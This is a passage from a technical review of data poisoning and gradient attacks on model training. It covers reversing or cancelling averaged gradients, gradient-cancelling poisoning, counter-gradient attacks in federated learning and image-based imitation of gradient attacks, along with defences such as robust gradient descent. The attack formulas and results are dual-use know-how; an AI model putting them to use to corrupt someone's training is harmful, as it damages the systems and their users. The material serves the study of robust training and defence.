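| 100 examples | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Full data set | 0.077 | 0.146 |

A step size of 0.05 is therefore stable with the full data set but not with batches of 100. Momentum nearly doubles the largest stable step size for the full data set but cuts it to a fifth of its value for batches of 100.

Small batches lower the largest stable step size even when the data are clean. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) derives exact limits for a linear model with normally distributed inputs. For 100 independent inputs of variance 1, the largest stable step size is 2 with the full gradient, about 1 with batches of 100 and about 0.02 with single examples. Heavier tails in the inputs lower the single-example limit. Even below this limit, noise in the outputs leaves a persistent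 error, which grows without bound as the step size approaches the limit.

The same feedback appears in the gradient noise. In a simple regression worked out in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), the variance of a single-example gradient is (θ − θ*)² + 1, so gradients get noisier as θ moves away from θ*. The poisoned inputs above raise the coefficient of (θ − θ*)² from 1 to about 61,800.

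*Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect in a linear regression whose outliers average out to zero. Full gradient descent was steady, but large perturbations disrupted stochastic gradient descent using one example per step. The paper's algorithm, which caps the loss of each example, also used one example per step but stayed close to the path of full gradient descent.

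These limits concern the expected squared error, which a few extreme runs can dominate. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) points out that typical runs can stay bounded at somewhat larger step sizes. In the poisoned example with single-example batches and η = 0.1, each poisoned draw multiplies the error by −249, and each clean draw multiplies it by 0.9. About 52 clean draws cancel the growth from one poisoned draw, and on average 99 clean draws separate consecutive poisoned ones. A typical run therefore converges, with large spikes in the error along the way, although the expected squared error grows without limit. With batches of 100 at the same step size, most batches contain at least one poisoned point and typical runs diverge.

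Neural networks show similar spikes without any attacker. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, using the full data set at every step. They tracked the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next and found pairs of groups that pull the network's weights in opposite directions. For example, treating a blue-sky background as a sign of a plane lowers the loss on images of planes but raises it on images of other objects against the sky.

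The gradients of two such groups can cancel while their curvatures add up, so a network can settle between them and still be close to instability. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw the losses of the two groups swing in opposite directions by growing amounts until the overall loss spiked. The images in these groups had much larger gradients and curvature than randomly chosen ones. They only conjecture that the groups cause the instability, and they identified the groups partly by eye. Unlike a quadratic model, a network can recover from a spike, because the spike may move it to a region with lower curvature.

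### Smaller steps, clipping and adaptive optimisers

Many training schedules shrink the step size, so it eventually falls below the stability limit, but the error may grow too large before then. In the poisoned example with the full gradient and a step size of 1/t at step t, the error grows by a factor of about five million in the first 12 steps, but by step 26 it is smaller than at the start. With a step size of 1/√t, the error grows for 168 steps, by a factor of more than 10⁵⁵, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store.

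The slower schedule is safe if the loss limits the gradient. *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss* (2020) proves convergence for steps proportional to 1/√t with the absolute loss, whose gradient depends only on the input and the sign of the error. The convergence rate depends on the share of outliers but not on how extreme they are.

Norm clipping shortens the mean gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit c, so no step can be longer than ηc. With c = 1 and η = 0.1, θ in the poisoned example ends up within about 0.06 of the clean solution, usually jumping back and forth across it. But clipping the mean does not change its direction, which the outliers may have determined. Clipping every example's gradient before averaging limits how much each outlier can contribute to the mean, and is itself an aggregation rule.

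Adam, an adaptive optimiser, divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 therefore hardly changes the steps. This prevents the explosive growth described above, but an isolated outlier can still stall training. With Adam's standard settings, a single gradient 1,000 times its usual size raises the divisor about 32-fold. Ordinary steps then shrink to about 1/32 of their usual length, and the effect takes several thousand steps to wear off. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their poisoned images slowed training with Adam but did not make it diverge.

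### Reversing or cancelling the average

An attacker who can report gradients directly does not need to exploit the curvature, because one worker can dictate the result of any fixed weighted sum, as Blanchard and colleagues proved. If the workers' vectors V₁, …, Vₙ have non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₙ, the last worker obtains a chosen result U by sending

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, those terms cancel out and leave U. The attacker can repeat this every round and so choose every update.

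An attacker can reverse the average gradient, so that training climbs the loss. If 99 honest workers each send the gradient g, the hundredth must send −199g to make the average −g. With ten attackers among a hundred workers, each needs to send only −19g. On a quadratic loss with curvature 1, every step then multiplies the error by 1 + η, where η is the step size. At η = 0.1, an error of 2 grows to about 235 in 50 steps. Reducing the step size fixes overshooting, but here it only slows the climb, because 1 + η exceeds 1 for every positive η.

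The attacker can also make the average perpendicular to the clean gradient. To a first approximation, a small step in that direction leaves the clean loss unchanged, so training stalls while the parameters keep moving. The loss still rises slowly, because a straight step at right angles to the line towards the minimum ends slightly further away. On a quadratic loss with curvature 1 in every direction, perpendicular steps as long as the clean gradient steps would double the distance from the minimum in about 140 steps at η = 0.1. In a model with only one parameter, the attacker has to cancel the average completely, which one worker in a hundred can do by sending −99g.

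These attacks work without exact knowledge of g. Suppose the attacker in the −199g example uses an estimate of g that is off by d. The attacker multiplies this error by 199, but averaging reduces the factor to 1.99, so the average becomes −g − 1.99d. It still points uphill if d is less than half as long as g.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested both attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using only an estimate of the clean gradient. Under plain averaging, the model's best accuracy at any point in training was between 9.8% and 10.2%, no better than guessing among ten classes. This held at every contamination share they tried, from 1% to 48%, and for both ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Without an attack, Adam reached 67.1%. Adam's rescaling limits step length, but a parameter whose gradients are consistently reversed still moves the wrong way.

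## Turning a wanted gradient into training data

An attacker who reports gradients directly can send any vector, but one who can only contribute data has to find examples whose gradients add up to the vector they want. A formula gives these examples for linear regression, but for most other models the attacker has to search for them. The search can fail because no suitable examples exist or because it stops before finding them. So far, attackers who insert the poison once, before training, have done much less damage to neural networks than those who can add new examples at every step.

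### Poison inserted once

Gradient cancelling, the attack that Lu and colleagues used to test their threshold τ, turns the balance condition into an optimisation problem. The attacker fixes a target w, computes the clean mean gradient g at w, and chooses poisoned points z₁, …, zₘ to minimise

½ ‖g + r × (mean of ∇ℓ(w; zⱼ) over the poisoned points)‖²

where r is the poisoning ratio. If the minimum is zero, the clean and poisoned gradients cancel at w. The target never moves during the search, so the attacker does not have to retrain the model to see what each change in the poison would do.

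The search starts from copies of randomly chosen clean examples and repeatedly moves each copy in the direction that shortens the mixed gradient. If a copy leaves the permitted range, the search returns it to the nearest permitted value. Lu and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the labels.

In the earlier logistic regression, every clean point has x̃ = 1. If the target is w = −0.1 and inputs can be no larger than 5 in magnitude, the clean mean gradient at the target is −0.525. At r = 0.28, a poisoned copy of a clean point adds −0.147, for a total of −0.672. As the search lowers the copy's x̃, the total rises, reaching zero, up to rounding, at x̃ = −5. The copy keeps its label, but its input is now on the wrong side of zero, so it affects training exactly as a mislabelled example would.

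At r = 0.1 the search also ends at −5, but the poison cancels only about a third of the clean gradient. Training on the mixed data ends at about w = 0.33 instead of −0.1. The model still classifies every clean point correctly, but gives the correct class a probability of only 0.58. In real data some examples lie close to the boundary, so an attack that falls short of its target can still cause many errors.

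Lu and colleagues point out that the problem is convex if the attacker optimises over distributions of poison, because the mean gradient is linear in the distribution. Their practical version instead moves a fixed number of equally weighted points. The objective need not be convex in the positions of those points, so the search can get stuck at a poor solution.

Gradient cancelling refines the KKT attack of Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, which is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that hold at an optimum. Both attacks fix a target first and then look for data that would make it optimal. Koh and his co-authors showed that if poison can reach a target at all, two distinct points are often enough. The attacker may have to repeat those points many times, so this does not reduce the share of poison needed. The attack by Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, whose lower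 bound came up earlier, also aims at a target but has to retrain the model in every round. With gradient cancelling, Lu and colleagues extended the KKT approach to any loss, applied it to neural networks and chose more harmful targets.

They took those targets from an attack called gradient-based parameter corruption, which overwrites a trained model's weights directly, within a limit on their relative change. An attacker who can only poison data cannot do this, but the attack shows which small changes to the weights do the most harm. On MNIST, an earlier poisoning attack called TGDA changed the weights of a small convolutional network by 74% but lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points, because it moved the weights in a mostly harmless direction. Overwriting the weights with a change of at most 50% lowered accuracy by 24.8 points.

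The table shows the test accuracy lost, in percentage points, in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The last two columns are for r = 0.03. Gradient matching is another earlier attack.

| Data and model | Estimated τ | Weights overwritten | Gradient cancelling, r = 0.03 | Gradient cancelling, r = 0.1 | Gradient cancelling, r = 1 | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.15 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
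| MNIST, three-layer network | 2.48 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.98 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Gradient matching looks for poisoned data whose gradient points the same way as the gradient of a reversed loss, which rewards wrong answers. It matches the direction but not the length, so it doesn't guarantee that training ends at any particular set of parameters.

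At r = 0.03 the poison cannot come close to reaching any target in the table, yet gradient cancelling did between two and seven times as much damage as the better of the two older attacks. In 2023 this was good evidence that earlier poisoning attacks had been weak partly because they used weak search methods. The advantage was smaller with more poison. At r = 1, TGDA lowered the ResNet-18 model's accuracy by 17.2 points, and gradient cancelling lowered it by 18.3.

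The MNIST figures for gradient cancelling also depend on allowing the poison's pixel values to fall outside the valid range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss at r = 0.03 fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network and from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer network. Both reduced losses are still larger than those caused by the older attacks.

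The attacker in these experiments needs the clean training data, the model's architecture and the loss function to compute g, and finds a harmful target by corrupting a trained model. The attacker doesn't need to watch or influence the training run itself. Lu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, using the same random seed for every attack.

None of the neural networks in the table fell to chance level, even with as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Bouaziz and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that earlier poisoning attacks on neural networks could lower performance only slightly. They mention one 2023 paper that claimed an availability attack, but that attack needed at least 80% poisoned data and still did less damage than attacks on gradients.

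### Matching a gradient attack with a data set

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, in one class of convex problems, limiting an attacker to supplying data barely weakens the attack. Their proof covers the personalised federated learning described earlier, in which each user fits a local model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model.

Their theorem assumes that every user's loss is convex and that the step size is constant. It also assumes a property they call local PAC* learning (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It means that a user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a local model as close as desired to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users submit. Users want this property because without it some of them could never get the model they prefer. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression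 have it when the inputs are varied enough.

Under these conditions, the following holds for any data from the other users and any target for the global model. If one user can bring the global model to the target by reporting a sequence of gradients that converges, then for any positive tolerance there is a data set that the same user could have submitted honestly to bring the model within that tolerance of the target. The converse also holds.

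The proof goes through an intermediate kind of attack, in which the user reports gradients computed from one fixed, dishonest local model. In the first step, the attacker replaces the reported gradients with such a model. If the reports settle at a vector G when the global model is at the target w, the attacker needs a local model whose penalty has the gradient G there. For a penalty of λ times the squared distance, that model is

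w − G/(2λ)

In the earlier example with ten honest users, λ was 1, the target was −1 and the attacker had to supply a gradient of 60, so the formula gives a local model of −1 − 60/2 = −31.

In the second step, the attacker replaces the dishonest local model with data. The attacker takes ordinary inputs, labels them as the model −31 would, and submits enough of them for the local PAC* property to take effect. The system then learns a local model close to −31, and the global model ends close to −1. With the example x = 1, y = −31, the global model ends at −0.54 with 10 copies, −0.95 with 100, and −0.995 with 1,000. The penalty always pulls the local model slightly back towards the global one, so the global model approaches the target without reaching it. The single extreme example described earlier reaches the target exactly, but only because linear regression allows that construction.

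An attacker who submits data may also be harder to catch. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the attacker can hand over the whole data set and prove that every computation on it was correct. Where there is no agreed right answer, as in content moderation, the attacker can also claim the data reflect a sincere opinion.

#### Finding the gradient without seeing the other users' data

To use this equivalence, the attacker first needs a working gradient attack. Farhadkhani and colleagues supply one, the counter-gradient attack. The attacker sees the global model before and after each update and knows the step size, so it can compute the sum of all the gradients. It subtracts its own report to get the sum of everyone else's. It then assumes that the others will send the same sum again and reports the gradient that would take the global model straight to the target.

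Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the global model has just moved from 0.5 to 0.2. The gradients summed to 30, so if the attacker sent 60, the others sent a total of −30. To reach the target of −1 in one step, the sum must be (0.2 + 1)/0.01 = 120, so the attacker sends 150, assuming the others will send −30 again. The honest gradients now total −36, however, and the model lands at −0.94. Over further rounds the error shrinks to zero and the attacker's gradient settles at 60. For the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the attack always converges to the target if the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough.

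They tested the attack on MNIST with a linear classifier and ten honest users, each with 6,000 images. The attacker wanted a model that labels each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. By reporting gradients, the attacker achieved this under the squared penalty. The attack failed when the penalty grew with the distance instead of its square, a change that caps the length of every user's gradient at λ.

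Farhadkhani and colleagues then replaced the gradients with data. They generated images for which the dishonest local model assigns roughly equal probability to every label. Such images lie near the boundaries between classes, so their labels carry the most information about where the boundaries are. Labelling random images with the same model would also work in principle, but could take a very large number of images. With 2,000 generated images against 60,000 honest ones, a poisoning ratio of 0.033, the global model learned the attacker's relabelling. Some of the generated images had pixel values outside the valid range. A version restricted to valid images worked equally well but needed considerably more images.

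The comparison with 60,000 images overstates how efficient the attack is, because in this form of learning a user's influence on the global model does not grow in proportion to the user's data. In the worked example, each honest user contributes a gradient of −6 when the global model is at −1, no matter how many examples hold the local model at 2. The attacker is one user against ten. As λ grows, the local models merge into the global one and the system becomes ordinary federated learning, where the number of examples matters again. In pooled logistic regression, the threshold τ would then limit which targets the attacker could reach.

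Deep neural networks generally lack the local PAC* property. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so no amount of data can identify one correct set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that their theory still covers the last layer if the earlier layers are fixed. But to attack that layer through data, an attacker needs inputs that the earlier layers turn into the required features. They suggest that generative networks could produce such inputs in some applications. Their attack on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network succeeded, but it started from the counter-gradient attack, so it does not show how easily an attacker could produce matching images.

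### Images that imitate a gradient at every step

For a whole neural network, no theorem guarantees that any training examples will produce the wanted gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore tested whether they could use images to imitate the gradient attacks that had reduced their CIFAR-10 classifier to chance accuracy.

The method for turning a wanted gradient into training data is borrowed from privacy research, where it is called gradient inversion. An eavesdropper who sees the gradient from someone's private training image searches for an image with the same gradient, and so recovers the private one. A solution must exist in that case because a real image produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may not match the gradient of any image, so the attacker has to settle for an image whose gradient is as close as possible.

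At each training step, the attacker uses the current weights to estimate the clean gradient from a separate set of similar images. The attacker uses this estimate to compute a malicious gradient, then searches for images and labels whose gradient approximates it, keeping every pixel within the valid range. The attacker adds the resulting images to the next training batch.

Bouaziz and colleagues imitated three malicious gradients. For the first, the search makes the poisoned average gradient point as directly against the clean gradient as possible, and for the second it makes them as close to perpendicular as possible. The third comes from an attack called Little Is Enough, which starts from the clean mean and shifts every coordinate by the same multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation. The multiple is chosen to move the combined gradient furthest. The poisoned gradient can then stay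 within the ordinary spread of the clean ones, which helps it get past a defence.

In a small preliminary test of a single poisoned step, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points of the XOR problem, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs exceeds 0.5. They then added copies of one mislabelled point to the data and took one more step of gradient descent. When the copies made up 10% of the data, the most damaging choice of point brought accuracy close to that of random guessing. When they made up 0.5%, one step was not enough to do this.

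#### Results with plain averaging

In the main experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used the learning rate that worked best without an attack and ran every setting four times. The poison made up 1% to 48% of each batch.

With stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, valid images that imitated the Little Is Enough attack made three of the four runs diverge at a contamination share of 1%. This result is the basis for the paper's claim to present the first data poisoning attack that reduces a neural network to chance level. At the same share, images that imitated the reversed or perpendicular gradient at most slowed training slightly, although reporting those gradients directly had destroyed the model. Images can therefore do the same kind of damage as direct gradient attacks, but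 much less reliably.

The 1% figure applies to each batch, not to a data set collected beforehand. The attacker makes new images at every step, so over 50 epochs they add up to about half as many distinct images as in the clean training set. Keeping the best version of the model from earlier in the run also reduced the damage.

Adam withstood the images much better than the direct gradient attacks. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, in epoch 4. With 10% of images imitating the reversed gradient, its best was 63.6%, in epoch 19, and with 20% it was 61.2%, in epoch 34. An attacker could therefore make training take several times longer without ruining the model. Vision transformers, another type of image classifier usually trained with Adam or similar methods, were also vulnerable, but the attack needed more poison and succeeded less often.

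The attack did the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when the images had to be valid, and least when each image also had to lie very close to a real one. As in the earlier low-dimensional examples, the attack's strength depended on what the trainer accepted. With images, these limits also affect whether a person looking through the data would notice anything odd.

#### Results with MultiKrum

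Bouaziz and colleagues repeated the experiment with MultiKrum, an aggregation rule that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. They set it to tolerate 10% contamination. With 5% poison, MultiKrum almost never selected images that imitated a reversed gradient. It selected images that imitated the Little Is Enough attack 91% of the time, and these images sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

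Poisoned images could pass the filter without the attack succeeding. At a share of 1%, the rule selected 92% of the Little Is Enough images, but a gradient close enough to the others to pass may be too close to do much harm. Overall, MultiKrum made training more robust to the poisoned images but slightly reduced accuracy. Once the poison exceeded the tolerated 10%, the rule no longer worked as a defence, and at 20% it accepted between 85% and 91% of the poisoned images from all three attacks.

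#### Access to the training run

This attacker must know the current weights at every step and be able to insert new examples into every batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call the threat model impractical for now. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that beyond a certain size, a larger supply of similar data hardly helped the attacker. They also wrote that the search took too much computation for them to try larger models and data sets.

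Someone who publishes web pages for a developer to collect has none of this access. The experiment is more relevant to systems that keep training on what users submit, though even there an outsider would rarely see the weights after every update. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open how well the attack works when the attacker must estimate the weights from a substitute model or can insert poison only a few times.

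### A difference on unseen data

An attack can also affect how well a model performs on examples it did not train on. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares data poisoning and arbitrary gradients on this measure, in a setting where f of n workers misbehave and the server uses a robust aggregation rule. Earlier research had shown that similar guarantees hold under both attacks for the loss on the honest workers' training data. But in experiments, models had often performed worse on unseen data when workers reported arbitrary gradients, and nobody knew whether arbitrary gradients were a more powerful attack or the poisoning attacks tested were just weak.

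Boudou and colleagues measure uniform stability, which is the most that replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any example. If this change can be large, the model may depend on accidents of its training set. The measure is an upper bound on the expected gap between training loss and loss on unseen data.

For convex losses, they prove that data poisoning worsens stability by an amount proportional to

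f/(n − f)

which equals the poisoning ratio r if all workers hold the same amount of data. Gradient attacks can worsen it by at least an amount proportional to

√(f/(n − 2f))

when a third or more of the workers misbehave. With 5 of 15 workers misbehaving, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1. With 7 of 15, they are about 0.9 and 2.6. Both leave out constant factors, so only their growth is comparable. When fewer than a third misbehave, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound for gradient attacks, proportional to √(f/(n − f)), but no strong lower bound to match it. The gap is therefore not proven at the small shares that most poisoning research considers.

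Their lower bound for gradient attacks uses the following construction. Suppose 15 workers each send a one-number gradient, and the server averages the set of 10 with the smallest variance. Five honest workers send 1 and five send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The other five workers are attackers. If they all send 2, the server picks the five 2s and the five 1s, whose variance is only 0.25. Their average is 1.5, so the model moves steadily in one direction even though the honest gradients cancel.

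A single honest example can determine whether the attack takes place. Replacing it changes one worker's report slightly. The attackers can see all the reports, and they have agreed to send an enormous number if they notice this change. The server discards that number and averages the honest reports, so the model hardly moves.

A data poisoner could not produce the 2s, because no valid example in the construction has a gradient above 1. It also could not react to what the honest workers send, because it must choose the data before training starts. Poison can still affect stability, because a small change in the parameters may lead the server to select a different group of workers. But the loss function limits how far apart the gradients of those groups can be, which gives the smaller rate.

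Boudou and colleagues also construct a problem in which the gap between training loss and loss on unseen data is exactly proportional to their stability measure, so loose bounds alone do not explain the difference between the attacks. In simulations with 15 workers, a specially designed gradient attack caused much more instability than the best poisoning attack, and the instability grew with the number of attackers. These results describe worst cases and do not imply that gradient attacks harm generalisation more than poisoning does on every data set.

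This result is compatible with the equivalence proved by Farhadkhani and colleagues, because the two theorems let the attacker choose the data at different points. In the equivalence, the attacker picks a data set to suit the honest data, and could pick another if one honest example changed. The stability analysis holds the poisoned data fixed while one honest example changes, so the attacker cannot adapt. The equivalence also covers only gradient reports that settle to a limit, and it applies to a system that adds up all the users' gradients, whereas the stability analysis applies to a server that discards some of them.

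The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments falls between these two cases. This attacker can submit new images at every step, and so can react to the training run as the gradient attacker does, but can send only gradients that real images produce. The smaller rate for data poisoning assumes a data set chosen in advance, so it does not apply to this attacker.

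## Why a robust gradient estimate keeps descent near the clean solution

The attacks so far all distort an average of gradients. Prasad and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient of the clean risk is the mean of the per-example gradients over the clean population. Statisticians have methods for estimating a mean from contaminated data. In robust gradient descent, the trainer applies one of these methods to the per-example gradients at every step and uses the estimate to update the model. The estimate always contains some error, but if the clean risk curves upwards strongly enough in every direction, that error can move the end point of training only a limited distance.

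### A robust loss or a robust gradient

An older approach, M-estimation, changes the loss so that extreme examples count for less. The Huber loss, for instance, caps the gradient for any given input, but the cap grows with the size of the input, so extreme inputs can still do harm.

Suppose the clean inputs are 1 and −1, the outputs are exact, θ* = 2 and the Huber threshold is 1. As an earlier example showed, poison at x = 1, y = −298 in 1% of the data moves the least-squares solution to −1. With the Huber loss, the same poison adds at most 0.01 to the mean gradient, and θ ends at 1.99. But if the attacker submits x = 200, y = 0 instead, the poison can add up to 2 to the mean gradient, while the clean points can add at most 0.99 in the opposite direction. Training then ends at θ = 0.0025 with the Huber loss, slightly further from θ* than the 0.0049 reached with least squares.

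A trainer who kept the squared loss but used the median of the per-example gradients at each step would reach θ = 2, because 99% of those gradients equal θ − 2 at every θ.

Some M-estimators resist extreme inputs, but Prasad and colleagues point out that the classical methods with the strongest guarantees require solving non-convex problems for which no efficient algorithm is available. Robust gradient descent only has to estimate a mean at each step, and efficient estimators for that exist even in high dimensions. Prasad and colleagues use one published by Kevin Lai and co-authors in 2016, which concentrates on the directions in which the gradients vary most.

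### From gradient error to parameter error

Let d be the distance from θ to θ*. Prasad and colleagues require that, with high probability, the error of the gradient estimate is at most

αd + β

β limits the error in the gradient estimate at the clean solution, and α limits how fast that error grows with distance. Linear regression needs the α term because its per-example gradients spread out as θ moves away from θ*, which makes outliers harder to detect. With one standard normal input and noise of variance 1, the gradients have variance 1 + 2d² at distance d from θ*, so their standard deviation is 1 at θ* and about 14 at a distance of 10. When the model only estimates a mean, the gradient θ − z has the same spread at every θ, so α can be zero.

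The result also depends on the curvature of the clean risk. If the curvature is at least m in every direction, the risk is strongly convex with constant m, and if it is at most L, the risk is smooth with constant L. With the step size η = 2/(m + L), one step along the exact gradient multiplies d by at most (L − m)/(L + m). The error in the gradient adds at most η(αd + β). Together these give

new distance ≤ κ × old distance + ηβ, where κ = (L − m)/(L + m) + ηα

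If κ is less than 1, the contribution of the starting point shrinks at every step, and the distance after many steps is at most

ηβ / (1 − κ)

This is the error floor.

For example, let m = 1 and L = 3, so that η = 0.5. An exact step at least halves the distance. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, κ is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, each step adds at most 0.05, and the floor is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. From a starting distance of 10, the bound falls to 6.05, 3.68 and 2.26 in the first three steps, and to 0.18 after ten. Prasad and colleagues' theorem omits the factor η and gives the floor as β/(1 − κ), which is 0.25 here. Their proof supports the smaller figure, 0.125, and supports the theorem's formula only when η is at most 1.

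With this step size, κ is below 1 exactly when α is below m, and the floor simplifies to β/(m − α). At a distance d, the clean gradient is at least md long, and the error can be as long as αd + β. The clean gradient is therefore longer than the error whenever d is above β/(m − α), but an attacker may be able to hold training at that distance. In one dimension with a curvature of 1, the clean gradient at d = 0.125 is 0.125 long, and an error of 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 cancels it. If α were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the floor would rise to 1, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

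As long as the robust gradient estimator satisfies the error condition, the largest safe step size depends on the curvature of the clean risk, so correctly labelled outliers with huge inputs can no longer make training diverge.

The proof uses a fresh portion of the data at each step because the error condition is guaranteed for any θ fixed in advance, whereas θ during training depends on the data already used. Taking more steps makes each portion smaller and β larger, so it is best to stop once the contribution of the starting point has fallen below the floor, which takes nine steps in the example. Prasad and colleagues expect that a more complicated proof could avoid splitting the data.

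### Why more data does not remove the floor

With clean data, β is only sampling error and vanishes as the sample grows. With contaminated data, part of β remains. Suppose the trainer knows only that the clean gradients have a standard deviation of s in one direction. An attacker can place a share ε of the data at a distance of s/√ε from the mean. Clean data with that standard deviation could contain such points too, so the trainer cannot safely discard them, and they shift the mean by

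ε × s/√ε = s√ε

At ε = 1%, the poisoned gradients lie 10 standard deviations from the clean mean and shift the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. Collecting more data from the same source leaves ε and the shift unchanged.

If the trainer knows that the clean gradients are normally distributed, points that far out are suspicious, and the possible shift is smaller, roughly proportional to ε, as in the earlier example with two candidate means. Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023), in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, summarise earlier results for linear regression. The best possible error is proportional to ε when the clean data are normal with equal variance in every direction, and to √ε when the inputs only have bounded fourth moments, a much weaker limit on extreme values. At ε = 1%, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1, apart from constant factors.

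Extreme values that belong to the clean distribution are less of a problem. Prasad and colleagues also analyse heavy-tailed data with no attacker, using an estimator that splits the gradients into blocks and takes a kind of median of the block means. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data reduces it about tenfold.

### Noise, dimension and conditioning in linear regression

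For linear regression with p inputs and noise of standard deviation σ, Prasad and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the floor is at most a constant times

σ√(ε log p)

when the input variances are fixed. Quadrupling the contamination share doubles this bound, and going from 10 inputs to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7. Without noise the floor is zero, because every clean gradient is then exactly zero at θ*, which leaves an attacker no spread to hide in.

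The tolerable contamination share depends on α, which in this problem is proportional to L√(ε log p). Since α must stay below m, ε must be below a constant times

m² / (L² log p)

Here m and L are the smallest and largest variances of the inputs across all directions. If L/m rises from 2 to 10, the tolerable share falls by a factor of 25. In logistic regression, the spread of the gradients does not grow with distance in the same way, so α is zero and the limit on ε does not depend on the dimension.

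For linear regression, a better estimator could raise the limit but not remove it. Prasad and colleagues consider standard normal inputs, noise of variance 1 and an infinite sample. At the starting point, the clean gradient has length d, and the per-example gradients have a standard deviation of up to √(1 + 2d²). Any estimator can be wrong by at least a constant times ε times that standard deviation. If that error exceeds d, the attacker can make the estimate zero, and training never leaves its starting point. Starting further from the clean solution does not help much, because the spread grows with the gradient.

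A trainer could instead robustly estimate the averages in the formula for the linear regression solution once, without gradient descent. The error of this plug-in estimator grows with the length of θ*. The formula includes the average of xy, which is minus the gradient at θ = 0, and the per-example gradients there vary more when θ* is longer. If θ* has length 10, their standard deviation is about 14 in the worst direction. Robust gradient descent makes a new estimate at each step, and this standard deviation falls towards 1 as θ approaches θ*.

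### How the method compared with older ones

Prasad and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on a linear regression with 10% contamination. The clean inputs were standard normal, every entry of θ* was 1, and the noise had variance 0.1. The outliers had inputs with variance p² and outputs of 0. The sample contained 1,000 examples per dimension, so sampling error was small.

The comparison included least squares, the Huber loss, the plug-in estimator and two methods that try to exclude outliers, TORRENT and RANSAC. TORRENT repeatedly fits least squares to the examples with the smallest residuals. RANSAC fits models to small random subsets and keeps one that agrees with many of the examples. The error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1 as the dimension grew, while every other method did poorly.

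A calculation for 100 inputs shows why the older methods perform poorly. The outliers' inputs are about 100 times as large as the clean ones, so they dominate least squares and pull every parameter from 1 to about 0.0009. The Huber loss fails for the same reason as in the example with x = 200. After the least-squares fit, the outliers have residuals of about 0.9 and the clean examples have residuals of about 10, so TORRENT discards clean examples and keeps the outliers. Its guarantees cover corrupted outputs but not corrupted inputs. RANSAC needs at least 100 examples to fit the 100 parameters, and only about one in 38,000 subsets of that size contains no outliers.

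However, simply removing examples with unusually long inputs would have caught nearly all of these outliers, and none of the competing methods included that step. The experiment shows a weakness of defences that use only residuals, but it gives little evidence of how well robust gradient descent works against an attacker who imitates clean data.

In this experiment, the error of robust gradient descent grew in proportion to ε rather than √ε. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives an upper bound for the worst contamination. Convergence slowed as ε rose, and when ε was high enough, the parameters stayed at their starting values.

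The results were similar for classification. Prasad and colleagues flipped the labels of one class among the outliers and made their inputs much larger. In high dimensions, ordinary logistic regression then misclassified almost every clean test example, and a linear support vector machine misclassified about half. Robust gradient descent's error again grew roughly in proportion to ε.

In one test, the methods reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered by ten square blocks, using a linear combination of 20 standard face images. Robust gradient descent had an average error of 0.09, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for a method designed for this task, 0.175 for TORRENT and 0.21 for least squares. The best possible reconstruction from those 20 images had an error of 0.05. On some images, every method failed. The blocks corrupted only the outputs, which TORRENT's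 guarantees cover, so the advantage of robust gradient descent does not depend on extreme inputs.

The estimator needs a value for ε, which the trainer usually doesn't know and can't choose by ordinary validation if the validation data are contaminated too. Prasad and colleagues instead trained models with several values of ε and chose among the models in a tournament. Each match compared two models on how well they predicted how often certain kinds of example occur. In their simulations, the winner was about as accurate as a model trained with the true ε.

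### What is lost without strong convexity

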